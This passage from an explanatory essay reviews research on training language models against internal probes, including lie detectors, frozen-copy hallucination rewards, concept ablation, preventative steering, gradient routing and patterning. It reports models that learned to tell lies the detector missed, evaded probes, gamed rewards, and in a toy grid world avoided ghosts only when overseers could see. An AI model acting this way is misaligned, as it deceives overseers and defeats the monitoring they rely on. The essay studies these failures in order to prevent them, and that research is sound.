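The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. Cundy and Gleave fitted it to 5% of the data, using the true labels. They also tried a detector built from SAE features with labels related to deception, but it did clearly worse, scoring 0.903 against the linear probe's 0.993 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

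For the rest of the data, a truthful answer was worth 1 point, a lie that the detector caught −1, and a lie that it missed 2. A standard formula turned these values into simulated preferences:

chance of preferring the lie = exp(lie's value) / (exp(lie's value) + exp(truth's value))

A lie that the probe misses is preferred to the truth 73% of the time. A lie that it catches is preferred about 12% of the time by this formula, although the paper gives 5%.

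Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these preferences using two methods, DPO and GRPO. DPO is off-policy, so the model learns from answers already in the dataset. GRPO is on-policy, so the model writes its own answers, eight per question, and learns from their scores. A separate reward model, trained on the preferences, gave those scores. Cundy and Gleave used the detector only to label the data, so it never scored the new answers during training.

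The results depended heavily on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. The table shows how often three trained models lied on 100 test questions.

| Training method | Detector's true positive rate | Answers that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the change was abrupt. Models lied in more than 85% of their answers when the true positive rate was below roughly 70 to 75%, and were mostly honest when it was above 90%.

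The values of the answers show that these models had learned something more specific than a general habit of lying. If a detector catches a share t of lies and a model cannot influence which ones, the average value of a lie is

t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

This is below the 1 point for the truth whenever t is above one third. At t = 57%, a typical lie from the dataset earns 0.29 points on average. A model that lied indiscriminately would therefore have scored worse than an honest one, so the model that lied in 93% of its answers must have learned to tell the kind of lies the detector missed. Cundy and Gleave confirm that the dishonest models evaded the training detector with very high probability.

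However, many of these lies scored just below the threshold used in training but well above typical truthful answers. With a lower threshold, the same detector could still catch a good share of them, but it would also raise more false alarms.

### Exploration and the KL penalty

DPO produced much less lying than GRPO with the same data, and the lying rate stayed under 25% for realistic detectors. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to exploration. A GRPO model tries several answers to each question and learns which ones score highly, while a DPO model has only one fixed pair of answers per question, so it is harder for it to learn what distinguishes the lies the detector misses.

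That makes DPO safer, but not obviously better at teaching honesty. The original Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers, mostly when the background facts included someone forcing it to lie or when the lie was harmless. The DPO model in the table lied in 15%, a modest improvement. GRPO reduced the rate to 8% with a strong detector, but its results with a weak one were very bad.

The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, mattered most when the detector was mediocre. At a true positive rate of about 68%, strengthening the penalty reduced lying under GRPO towards zero. When Cundy and Gleave set the penalty's strength, β, below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a true positive rate of about 91%, β made much less difference.

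The best possible model under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. This suggests why the change can be so sharp. As an invented example, suppose the starting model is almost always truthful, but one answer in a million is a lie that the detector misses, and such a lie earns 1 point more than the truth. With β = 0.1, training can multiply the odds of such a lie by exp(10), or about 22,000, which brings it to about 2% of answers. With β = 0.05, the factor is exp(20), or about 485 million, and nearly every answer becomes a missed lie. Real training may never reach this optimum, but the example shows that a KL penalty can keep a lie rare without removing the reward for telling it.

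Another result complicates the advice to use a detector that catches more lies. Cundy and Gleave tried a cheaper scheme that relied on the detector alone, with no labeller to correct its mistakes. Lying declined as the detector's true positive rate rose to between 80 and 90%, then increased as the detector began to flag many honest answers. This result is preliminary, and one run accounts for much of it.

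Another experiment used a reward model that learned from the exact values instead of noisy preferences. Models then lied more at a given true positive rate. They lied about 25% of the time when the detector's true positive rate was 88%, and about 90% of the time when it was 70%. A better reward model reproduces the detector's mistakes more accurately, and training can then exploit them.

### From small models to frontier models

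This last result makes it hard to predict what would happen with larger models. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and all three sizes were mostly honest when the detector caught more than 90% of lies. Detectors score higher on larger models, from 0.981 on the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 on one with 70 billion. But larger models learn from fewer examples, so a larger reward model could learn the detector's blind spots from fewer missed lies. These two effects would work against each other, and nobody has run the full experiment on a frontier model.

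Two of the safeguards, strong KL penalties and off-policy training, may also be unavailable. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers increasingly train reasoning models with very weak KL penalties. Off-policy methods such as DPO usually give weaker results than on-policy ones, and a company that gave up exploration to prevent evasion would lose much of what it wants from reinforcement learning.

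The runs were also short. Each 400-step run in Wong and colleagues' study contained about 102,000 attempts, so a missed hack that occurs once in 10,000 attempts would appear about ten times. In a run of 100 million attempts, it would appear 10,000 times. This lends some support to the complaint in *No, detached linear probes won't save us* that good results may partly reflect how little reinforcement learning the researchers did. However, Wong and colleagues doubled the length of their runs on easy problems and found only minor changes in hacking.

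Both groups of researchers could also label every hack or lie, and Cundy and Gleave counted an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicted the facts in the prompt. The most effective probes were trained on examples of the hack that the team wanted to prevent. A frontier run may produce new hacks that no probe was trained on. This happened on a small scale in the biography task, where the probe missed most of the new hacks. Qwen3-4B answered without a chain of thought, so these coding experiments don't show what a model that reasons at length would do under the same penalty.

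The selection argument assumes that evasion first arises by accident, and that training may or may not reinforce it. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* concedes that the argument probably fails for a superintelligence that actively reasons about how to subvert the probe, because it could deliberately produce hacks that the probe misses, as often as it liked. The essay suggests that this would be difficult even for a very capable system, and compares it to a person trying to beat a brain scanner that detects their lies with 99.9% accuracy. None of the experiments tested a model that knew about the probe and tried to defeat it for reasons of its own.

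## Rewards read from a frozen copy of the model

A probe on a model in training can lose accuracy as the model's activations shift, even when no gradient passes through the probe. In Goodfire's experiment, Prasad and colleagues tried to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model makes up and presents as fact, in Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They put the probes on a frozen copy of the model to avoid rewarding such shifts.

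### From checked facts to probes

The team took about 21,000 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and biography from the Longfact++ dataset and had Gemma write four long answers to each. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picked out every name, date, citation or other checkable claim and looked up each one on the web twice. The team counted a claim as undecided if the two checks disagreed. Of about 5 million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported and 12% were undecided. The average answer contained about 15 unsupported claims.

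Next, the team showed Gemma each unsupported claim and asked it to maintain, correct or retract the claim. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of Gemma's corrections fixed the error, but 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing.

Four probes were trained with these labels on the original model's activations. One locates claims in the text, another estimates whether a claim is a hallucination, and the other two score corrections and retractions. All four are more complex than the linear probes described so far. The probe that locates claims is a small transformer, and the other three use attention, which lets a probe give some tokens more weight than others. On held-out examples, the hallucination probe scored 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

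### How the reward works

During training, the model being trained (the student) writes an answer, and the frozen copy reads it. When the hallucination probe scores a claim at 0.7 or higher, the student makes 32 attempts at a response. The copy reads each attempt, and the correction or retraction probe scores it. The copy also gives a written judgment of whether each attempt is readable and specific.

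Suppose the student wrote that a bridge opened in 1931, but it opened in 1937. The rewards below use invented probe scores.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable text | −0.2 |
| Defends 1931, or is too vague to be useful | 0 |
| Withdraws the date, probe score 0.9 | (0.9 − λ) × 0.65 |
| Gives 1937 instead, probe score 0.8 | 0.8 |

The number λ rises when more than 40% of valid responses are retractions and falls when fewer are. Without it, the student could learn to retract everything, which is easier than finding the right answer. If λ is 0.1, the retraction in the table gets a reward of 0.52, so a correction gets more only if its probe score would average above 0.52. This encourages the student to correct what it can get right and retract the rest.

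The reward applies only to these responses, not to the original answer. The hallucination probe selects the claims the student must respond to, but its score is not part of the reward.

The run lasted 360 updates, each using 32,768 responses of about 180 tokens, or roughly 2.1 billion tokens in total. This is consistent with Goodfire's claim that the method keeps working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning.

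### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The main result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations on 999 test questions, but most of that reduction depends on running the probes while the finished model writes. When a probe flags a claim, the model drafts 32 responses, the probes help choose one, and the model continues its answer from there. The averages below come from the paper's full results for three runs.

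| Setting | Unsupported claims per answer | Further reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | |
| Trained model on its own | 15.8 | 10% |
| Responses inserted as the model writes | 9.6 | 35% |
| After counting what those responses fix or spoil | 7.4 | 13% |

The 35% arises because an early correction stops the model from building on its mistake, and perhaps also makes it more careful. Without the new training, the original model achieves a total reduction of about 31% with the same probes and inserted responses. The trained model reaches about 57% even with a single draft per response, so training contributes a lot, but only the 10% persists when nobody runs the probes.

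Prasad and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled corrections and retractions. With the probes running, this reduced hallucinations by 39% in one run, but the model's own answers contained as many as before. In an earlier version of the project, they used Gemma's written assessment of its responses as the reward, and hallucinations increased.

The probes seem to extract information that Gemma doesn't express when asked. When the team sampled 256 responses from the untrained model and used the probes to choose among them, 34% of the detected hallucinations were fixed or properly retracted. When the team used Gemma's own 1 to 10 ratings of the same responses instead, the figure was 22%.

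Computing the probe rewards for 300 updates cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search. The $3,800 excludes the labels used to train the probes. At the same price per search, those labels would have cost roughly $58,000. Including them would reduce the saving on a single run from about 90-fold to between five- and six-fold, though later runs could reuse the probes.

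Other abilities changed little. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks stayed within about a point, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so it hadn't just become vague. Gemini rated its answers better 50.9% of the time.

The probes wrongly flag about one true claim per answer. The original model left 29 to 44% of these claims alone, but the trained model left almost none, because defending a flagged claim, even a true one, earned no reward. The 58% figure counts these mistakes as new errors. In about 3% of answers, a bad response disrupted what followed. For example, the model discussed a real court case, *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, then said it knew of no such case, and kept alternating between the two.

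### What freezing the copy prevents

The probe's score for a response can be written as

score = g(h₀(text))

Here h₀ gives the frozen copy's activations and g is the probe. The student's weights do not appear in the formula, so they can affect the score only by changing the text. The earlier trick of swapping two activations before the probe and swapping them back afterwards therefore does not raise the score.

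Freezing the copy also stops the reward from favouring internal states that the probe misses, because the same text in the same context always gets the same score.

Prasad and colleagues conclude in their summary that changing behaviour was far easier than changing representations. The experiment can't show this, because changing representations without changing the text could not raise the reward. It compares writing better responses with writing responses that only look better to the copy, both of which change the text.

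### Whether the probes still worked

The hallucination probe still worked on the student after training. Reading the student's own activations, it caught 61% of hallucinations, compared with 62% in the original model. This suggests little drift, but the student was never rewarded for lowering that probe's score.

The correction and retraction probes did supply the reward. The team tested them by using their scores to choose among 32 drafts from the trained student. When the probes read the student's activations, 55.3% of the caught hallucinations ended up fixed or properly retracted, compared with 55.5% when they read the frozen copy's. The probes, which were fitted to the original model, therefore still worked about as well on the student's activations.

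However, choosing the best of 32 drafts helped much less after training. It raised the success rate by about 14 points in the original model but only about 3 in the trained one, though it did replace some retractions with corrections. The harmless explanation is that most of the trained model's drafts already scored well on the probes, leaving little to choose between. But the remaining failures could also be mostly ones the probes can't detect. Agreement between the two sets of activations doesn't settle this, because the probes could miss the same failures on both.

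### A reward model built from features

An ordinary reward model is usually a language model with a linear function on its last layer. It learns to score answers from examples of which of two answers people chose. Fel and colleagues group frozen copies with reward models because both score the text that the student produces.

Ordinary reward models and Goodfire's probes differ mainly in how developers build them. Training a reward model usually changes the whole network, while the probes read the middle layers of the frozen copy and leave its weights unchanged. Prasad and colleagues argue that a large reward model can fit limited data in many wrong ways, and that a small probe on existing features has fewer ways to do so. This is plausible, and their experiment shows that features can provide a good reward. But they didn't train an ordinary reward model on the same labels, so the experiment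 doesn't show whether features provide a better one.

Reinforcement learning against hallucination doesn't need probes either. Wen, Lou and colleagues, in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, also train models on their own answers with detailed feedback. But Goodfire's frozen copy starts with the same weights as the student, so developers can afterwards move the probes onto the student to monitor it, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model.

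The method is therefore a weak example of designing internals. The developer uses the frozen copy's internals to shape the student's behaviour, but doesn't look inside the student during training to choose what it learns from the data, which is what McGrath proposes.

Rewards from a frozen copy also don't show whether the student produced an output for good or bad reasons. Detecting that difference was the main purpose of training on internals. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applicants. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but not whether the model's score depends on it.

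### Text that misleads the copy

A frozen reader can still make mistakes, and reinforcement learning can find them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested frozen reward models on small control tasks. Training worked where the reward model already captured the true goal. The reward model did not capture it on the Absent Supervisor task, so the system learned to exploit the reward and its performance collapsed.

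A reward can also be easy to raise but useless. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, researchers used SAE features to choose a robot's actions. They found actions with much higher feature rewards than random ones, but the robot did not succeed more often. Goodfire's probes had an advantage because the team had labels for the outcome it wanted.

Prasad and colleagues have fairly good evidence that their student did not mainly learn to mislead the copy. The share of caught hallucinations that the student fixed or properly retracted, as graded by Gemini, rose from 17% to 52%, counting a single draft each time. McGrath told The Cognitive Revolution that a student could fool this check too only by predicting what a stronger model with web search would find, which he considered implausible.

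The check is not fully independent, because Gemini also produced the labels that trained the probes. A student could score well without predicting Gemini's searches if it found a style of response that Gemini graded too generously. In one published example, the model replaced a citation it had invented, "Weinberg et al. (2010)", with a general statement about "numerous studies", and Gemini graded this as fixed. The new statement is true, but the reader still has no source. The team did check more than 500 examples by hand, including some of Gemini's grades.

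The full results also show that the student quickly learned the easiest way to earn the reward. By update 60, it already handled 53% of the caught hallucinations properly, almost entirely by retracting them. That share was about the same at the end, but by then nearly a third of the successes were corrections. The number of hallucinations in the student's own answers fell only later in the run. The limit on retractions, which the team had to design by hand, probably contributed a lot to these later changes.

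McGrath said that further training made the model incoherent before the probe signal failed, so the team stopped. A longer run would need some way to keep the text coherent, and might then reach the point where misleading the probes becomes easier than improving. *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) trained a model to evade probes, then had the original model read the trained model's text. At one layer, the probe's performance changed by a similar amount to what was found before, which hints that the wording alone may carry part of the evasion.

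### A copy that falls behind

The copy's activations keep their meaning because its weights never change, but the text it reads changes during training. Goodfire fitted the correction probe to the untrained model's attempts, most of which failed. By the end of training, the probe was scoring much better responses, with different mistakes. Developers could label some of the new responses and refit the probe on the same copy. This would not reward the student for making its own activations harder to read, which is the usual worry about refitting.

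A gap in knowledge between the copy and the student would be harder to fix. The copy has only the knowledge Gemma had at the start of training, which is enough if training mostly teaches the student to use that knowledge. If the student learned new facts during a long run, the copy might give a true correction a low score. Replacing the copy with a newer version of the student would close the gap, but the new copy would also contain anything the student had learned to hide.

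Moving a probe onto the student can also make the probe's old cutoff unreliable. *Honesty Is a Race* measured this in models that had never trained against the probe. The probe reads whether the model could derive an answer to a problem, and a positive score means it could. In ten runs where training went wrong, the probe still ranked problems well, scoring 0.92 to 0.99 out of 1, but even the problems without a derivable answer now had positive average scores. A developer who kept the old cutoff would have misread many of them, although a new cutoff would have fixed this. Goodfire's hallucination probe kept working at its original cutoff of 0.7.

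### From hallucination to deception

In the closest thing to a replication, also from Goodfire, Fel and colleagues used a frozen copy to train a model to be less harmful. At the same level of usefulness, this model produced less harmful text than one trained against continually updated probes, and it remained easier to monitor. This extends the method to a second property, but harmful content, like a false date, appears in the text that the copy processes.

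A frozen copy can detect some deception in the same way. In Cundy and Gleave's example of the app that recommended unsuitable content to children, the prompt describes the incident, so a frozen copy that reads both the prompt and the denial has the information it needs to detect the lie. If the student had instead learned about the incident during training and the prompt did not mention it, the denial would look like an ordinary reassurance to the copy, because the knowledge that makes it a lie would be in the student's weights.

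The student may also acquire a hidden goal after developers freeze the copy. The copy won't have that goal and may read the student's text as innocent. A probe on the student might detect the goal, but using that probe's score in training would bring back the pressure that the frozen copy was meant to avoid.

Deception also lacks a check like Gemini's, because a web search that can establish when a bridge opened can't establish why a model recommended one design over another. A student with a reason to mislead could produce convincing text deliberately, instead of finding the copy's mistakes by chance. McGrath and Balsam both qualified their support on The Cognitive Revolution. McGrath limited his claim about what is easier for a model to learn to this experiment. Balsam recommended the techniques for problems such as hallucination, where the stakes are low and researchers can measure the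 result carefully.

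## Changing activations and gradients while the model learns

Rewards computed from a frozen copy of a model shape the text the model writes, and its internals change in whatever way produces that text. Concept ablation fine-tuning, preventative steering, gradient routing and patterning try to shape the internals directly, without rewarding the model for a detector's score. Goodfire lists all four as inspirations for intentional design. Each method changes what the model can learn from its data, or what it must learn to fit the data.

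### Removing a concept from the activations

Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in 2025. The developer finds a direction v, of length 1, that represents an unwanted concept. On every training example, she replaces the activations h at a chosen layer with

h' = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v measures how much of the concept is in h, and the subtraction reduces that amount to zero. The edit stops when training ends.

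The edit also changes the gradient. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that backpropagation applies the same subtraction to the gradient, so earlier layers receive no signal through the removed direction. Editing only the gradient, as Goodfire did in its failed attempt to remove pirate speech, means later layers can still read the concept.

It doesn't even keep the earlier layers out of the removed direction, as *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) points out. Most weights affect several directions at once. After a small training step of size η, the activations change by about

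−η × JJᵀg'

where g' is the edited gradient and J records how much each activation responds to each weight. Suppose g' = (0, 1), so the developer has deleted the first direction, and JJᵀ has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). The activations then change by −η × (0.5, 1), which includes some movement along the first direction.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested the full edit on emergent misalignment, where a model trained on narrow bad data becomes malicious in general. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When the researchers removed a few directions at three layers during the same training, none of the 2,100 answers from three runs were misaligned.

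The paper reports a confidence interval with no width for this zero failure rate, but only because it resampled the same 2,100 answers, which contain no failures. A common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of independent observations, which gives 0.14% if every answer is independent and 3.6% if only the 83 clusters of evaluations are. Either rate would still be a very large improvement.

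### Adding the trait during training

Preventative steering does the opposite and adds the unwanted direction. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it in Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as malice or flattery. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, give the procedure. The developer asks the model the same questions with a prompt to be evil and with a prompt to be helpful, and averages the difference between the two sets of activations:

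e = average of (h with the evil prompt − h with the helpful prompt)

One method adds a trait vector e to the activation h during fine-tuning, giving h + αe, where α sets the strength, and removes the addition afterwards. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, training pushes the weights less toward producing it.

Chen and Arditi, in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (September 2025), tested this on a task any company might have. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each phrased in 20 ways. A true fact that is new to the model looks much like a made-up one, so the model can learn either the facts themselves or a general tendency to make things up.

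Ordinary training raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Adding a hallucination vector during training, strong enough to bring hallucination back to its original level, resulted in 79% accuracy. Subtracting the vector while the normally trained model wrote its answers reduced hallucination by the same amount, but accuracy fell to 37%.

A second experiment suggests that preventative steering also pushes the weights away from the trait. If fitting the data requires a trait of strength t and the vector supplies α, training pushes the weights towards t − α, which is negative if the data don't require the trait at all. On harmless medical data, preventative steering did reduce flattery and hallucination below their original levels, to about zero. Kaczér and colleagues also describe training as pushing the weights away from the trait to compensate.

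In a later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found weaker and less consistent effects. They fine-tuned three models on data that raised the expression of flattery or hallucination to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, hallucination was still at 70–95% and flattery at 28–76%. They added the vector at one layer, while Chen and Arditi added it at every layer, which may explain part of the difference.

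The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on the model's refusals, which it wasn't meant to control. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on one benchmark fell from 91% to 6%. Training on the hallucination data had apparently damaged the model's refusals, and the vector counteracted that damage. With a flattery vector on a Llama model, the share instead rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller change may be noise. Scores on a test of general knowledge barely moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these changes.

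### Sending updates to a chosen part of the network

Gradient routing lets the model learn the unwanted concept but controls where. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply the gradient by a mask that depends on the training example. At a chosen layer, their code computes

x = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

Here a is the layer's activations, m is the mask, and stop() passes a value forward but blocks the gradient. The two terms always add up to a, so the mask doesn't change the model's output. If a = (3, 1) and m = (0, 1), the next layer receives (3, 1), but only the weights behind the second activation learn from that example. After training, the developer can delete the part of the network that learned the unwanted material.

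In their largest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They sent the training updates for 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units damaged the model's predictions on all text, so they repaired the model with a little general training. They then tried to restore its virology knowledge by training it on two relevant documents.

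At the end, the loss was 0.182 higher than before the deletion on text about hazardous biology and 0.032 higher on general text. This means the model gave the correct next token about 17% less probability on hazardous biology and 3% less on general text. The gap was nearly as large when the team left out the 20 chosen tokens, so the method had removed more than those words. However, a 17% drop is far from complete removal of the model's knowledge of virology.

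Cloud and colleagues call this wider effect absorption. The chosen units also become useful for related text, which reduces the errors on that text, so training does less to teach other units the same thing. In another model, they sent only the token "California" to a single activation, and that activation also came to represent words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento".

If a probe misses some of the hardcoded solutions in a dataset, gradient routing might still move much of what the model learns from them into the same removable units as the solutions the probe caught, an effect called absorption. In a small model trained on children's stories, whenever some labels were missing, routing removed knowledge of forests and trees better than deleting the labelled stories did. When every label was present, the model trained without those stories resisted relearning best. Routing also made the model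 worse at the other stories, roughly in proportion to the amount of data routed.

One experiment resembles the coding model that behaves well only when someone might check. An agent on a small grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and the reward penalised ghosts only in episodes where the developers could see which square the agent had reached. The agent could tell which squares they could see. With ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid ghosts when the developers could see and to head for nearby ghosts when they couldn't.

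Cloud and colleagues instead sent what the agent learned in labelled episodes to a diamond module or a ghost module, then used only the diamond module. With labels for 5% of squares, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. The result is encouraging, but the labels recorded which square the agent reached, which is visible, and developers have no such labels for motives. Cloud and colleagues also note that whatever remains after the ghost module is deleted must behave coherently, which can't be taken for granted outside a toy world.

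### Choosing data for the structure it produces

The same problem of two rules that fit the same data is the subject of Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, who work at the research group Timaeus. They leave activations and gradients alone and change only the data. First they measure how a small increase in each example's share of the data would affect some feature of the network's structure. If dh lists the changes in the data, dμ the resulting changes in structure, and χ the measured effects, then

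dμ = χ dh

To get a wanted change in structure, they run this backwards:

dh = χ†dμ

The pseudoinverse χ† gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. For example, suppose adding one unit of example A raises a measure by 2 and adding one unit of example B raises it by 1. To raise the measure by 1, the pseudoinverse gives an increase of 0.4 units of A and 0.2 units of B.

The main test used small networks that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly formed. The training data fit two rules. One requires every bracket to close in the right order, and the other only requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The data contain no strings such as "))((", which satisfy only the second rule, so networks trained on the data can learn either rule.

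Wang and Murfet use the local learning coefficient, λ, to choose between the rules. It is low when the weights can vary a lot without making the predictions worse. In the Bayesian theory they use, if two solutions fit n examples equally well, the one with the lower coefficient is favoured by odds of roughly n to the power of the difference between the coefficients. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of 100 to 1. They acknowledge that it is only a hypothesis that ordinary training follows these odds.

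They then added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, so the new data was consistent with either rule. All 100 retrained networks learned to count. Their average accuracy on the strings that distinguish the rules fell from 0.310 to 0.004.

Steering towards the correct rule was harder. Strings with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised the average accuracy only to 0.497. They worked by making the correct rule simpler to fit, although Wang and Murfet had meant them to make the counting rule harder to fit. Their changes to the data were larger than the very small ones the theory describes.

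The method has also changed a circuit in a language model, though the model had only 3 million parameters. When Wang and Murfet ignored the loss on tokens that continued a phrase repeated from earlier in the text, the model barely formed the circuit that copies such phrases. The circuit formed sooner when they gave those tokens extra weight.

### When the model has another solution

Neel Nanda defends these uses by arguing that an intervention only has to be harder for the model to evade than some acceptable lesson is to learn. To see what this depends on, suppose that fitting the data requires changing the model's output by 1, and that the model can learn this change in two ways.

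The broad way uses the suppressed concept. Earlier layers write the concept somewhere that the intervention doesn't reach, with strength s, and later layers read it from there with the same strength, so it contributes s × s. The narrow lesson contributes n. The gap still to learn is 1 − s² − n. Gradient descent on half the squared gap increases s at a rate of s × gap and n at a rate of k × gap, where k measures how easy the narrow lesson is to learn. Comparing the two rates gives

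s = s₀ × exp(n/k)

where s₀ is the value of s at the start and n starts at zero. Training stops when s² + n = 1.

| Situation | s₀ | k | Final output that comes from the broad way |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.5 | 1 | 58% |
| Intervention, easy narrow lesson | 0.1 | 1 | 6% |
| Intervention, hard narrow lesson | 0.1 | 0.1 | 78% |
| Intervention, no narrow lesson | 0.1 | 0 | 100% |

The intervention is equally strong in the last three rows. It succeeds in the second because the narrow lesson closes the gap before the broad way has time to grow. Strengthening the intervention has a limited effect. With no narrow lesson, a tenfold reduction in s₀, from 0.1 to 0.01, less than doubles the time needed to reach s = 0.9.

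Emergent misalignment seems to meet the condition, at least sometimes. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that learning to be malicious in general takes a smaller change in the weights than learning only the narrow bad behaviour, and is more stable. So a model can learn only the narrow behaviour, but ordinary training tends not to produce that result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach a narrower solution by changing only the learning schedule, but found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar training loss.

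If preventative steering blocks only the broad lesson, the model should still learn the narrow one. Kaczér and colleagues tested whether the model learned each lesson, using an evil vector and four sets of bad data. The table gives the percentage of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers that another model judged misaligned. Each result comes from a single run.

| Training data | Unrelated questions: ordinary training | With the vector | Questions like the training data: ordinary training | With the vector |
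|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| Medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| Security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |
| Legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |

The code result matches the prediction from Nanda's argument, but on legal advice the vector also blocked most of the narrow lesson. This may be because deliberately bad legal advice is close to what an evil character would say, so the vector supplies much of it, whereas insecure code has less to do with an evil manner. Failing to learn bad legal advice is harmless, but the same overlap would be a problem if the narrow lesson were useful.

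A simpler method did better on this test. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary safe answers into the training data, choosing ones to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. The added answers reduced general misalignment by an average of 94%, compared with 97% for the vector, and left the narrow lesson intact on all four datasets. The model gave more incoherent answers than with the vector, though usually fewer than after ordinary training. In the calculation above, such data would make the broad way raise the loss, instead of only delaying it. For emergent misalignment at least, a developer may not need to intervene on the model's internals.

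### When the task needs the concept

In the last row of the calculation, the model has nothing acceptable to learn from the data, so training only pushes it to get around the intervention. Fel and colleagues study this in a simplified network with two linear layers. After the network has learned to use a concept, the developer removes the concept's direction between the layers. Since the removal is exact, the network can recover the concept only by rebuilding it in another direction. The developer can look for the concept again and remove the new direction too, but she will have to keep doing this if the data still require the concept.

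*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that trains a series of networks on the same data. Each network is blocked from using the three main directions in every layer of the earlier networks, so it has to find different features. Training becomes impossible once the blocked directions outnumber those available. In a layer with 64 directions, this would happen at the 22nd set of three. Practical networks have many more directions, which gives the developer more solutions to choose from but also gives the model more places to rebuild a concept.

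CAFT gave a weak result in what may be such a case. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, a 2025 paper, found that training on a narrow subject biases a model's activations in a way that reveals the subject. The researchers then used CAFT, repeating the training while removing five directions of this bias at the middle layer. The bias fell modestly but remained substantial in every model. Part of the bias may be knowledge of the subject, which the model had to learn.

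The clearest failure comes from reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics and tested it on 100 problems. Ordinary training raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%. Accuracy stayed at 66% when they added a weak evil vector during training, and fell to 38% when they added a strong one. Training with an inoculation prompt still raised accuracy to 91%.

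Mathematics doesn't depend on malice, so this isn't quite a case of suppressing a concept the task requires. A likely explanation is that in reinforcement learning the model has to write its own attempts with the vector in place, and the disturbance makes them worse. What the model does learn may also depend on the vector and fail once the developer removes it. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, someone else has already written the answers. *VSPO* (2026) does use steering in reinforcement learning, but to vary the model's attempts so that training has a wider range of behaviour to choose from.

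Another approach leaves the concept alone and blocks only the new link between it and the task. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds the unwanted direction from the change in the weights, without labels, and edits the gradients of those weights. The model can still use the concept in the useful ways it did before. This would suit the coding model, which needs to represent what a test file expects but shouldn't copy from it. The model would still need to be able to learn an honest solution.

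### What later training undoes

CAFT and preventative steering leave nothing in the finished model to resist new training. As long as later data fit the narrow lesson, the gap stays closed and nothing pushes the model towards the broad one. If new data open the gap again, the broad lesson is available at its original strength. Kaczér and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues saw something similar with another defence, a KL penalty. The penalty prevented general misalignment, but a small amount of further training without it brought the misalignment out.

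*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) wrote steering directions permanently into models' weights and then trained the models further. Behaviour often moved back towards what it had been even though the edit stayed in the weights, so a developer who inspected only the weights would wrongly conclude that the steering was still working. Across 20 runs, the amount of the edit lost was only weakly correlated with the amount of behaviour that returned. The correlation was 0.23, which could easily be due to chance.

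Gradient routing has the best evidence on whether its effects survive further training, because Cloud and colleagues tried to train back in what they had removed. But they used 20 training steps on two documents, and a company's later training would be far longer. Patterning offers no special protection against later training, because the preference for one rule depends on the data and can change when the data change.

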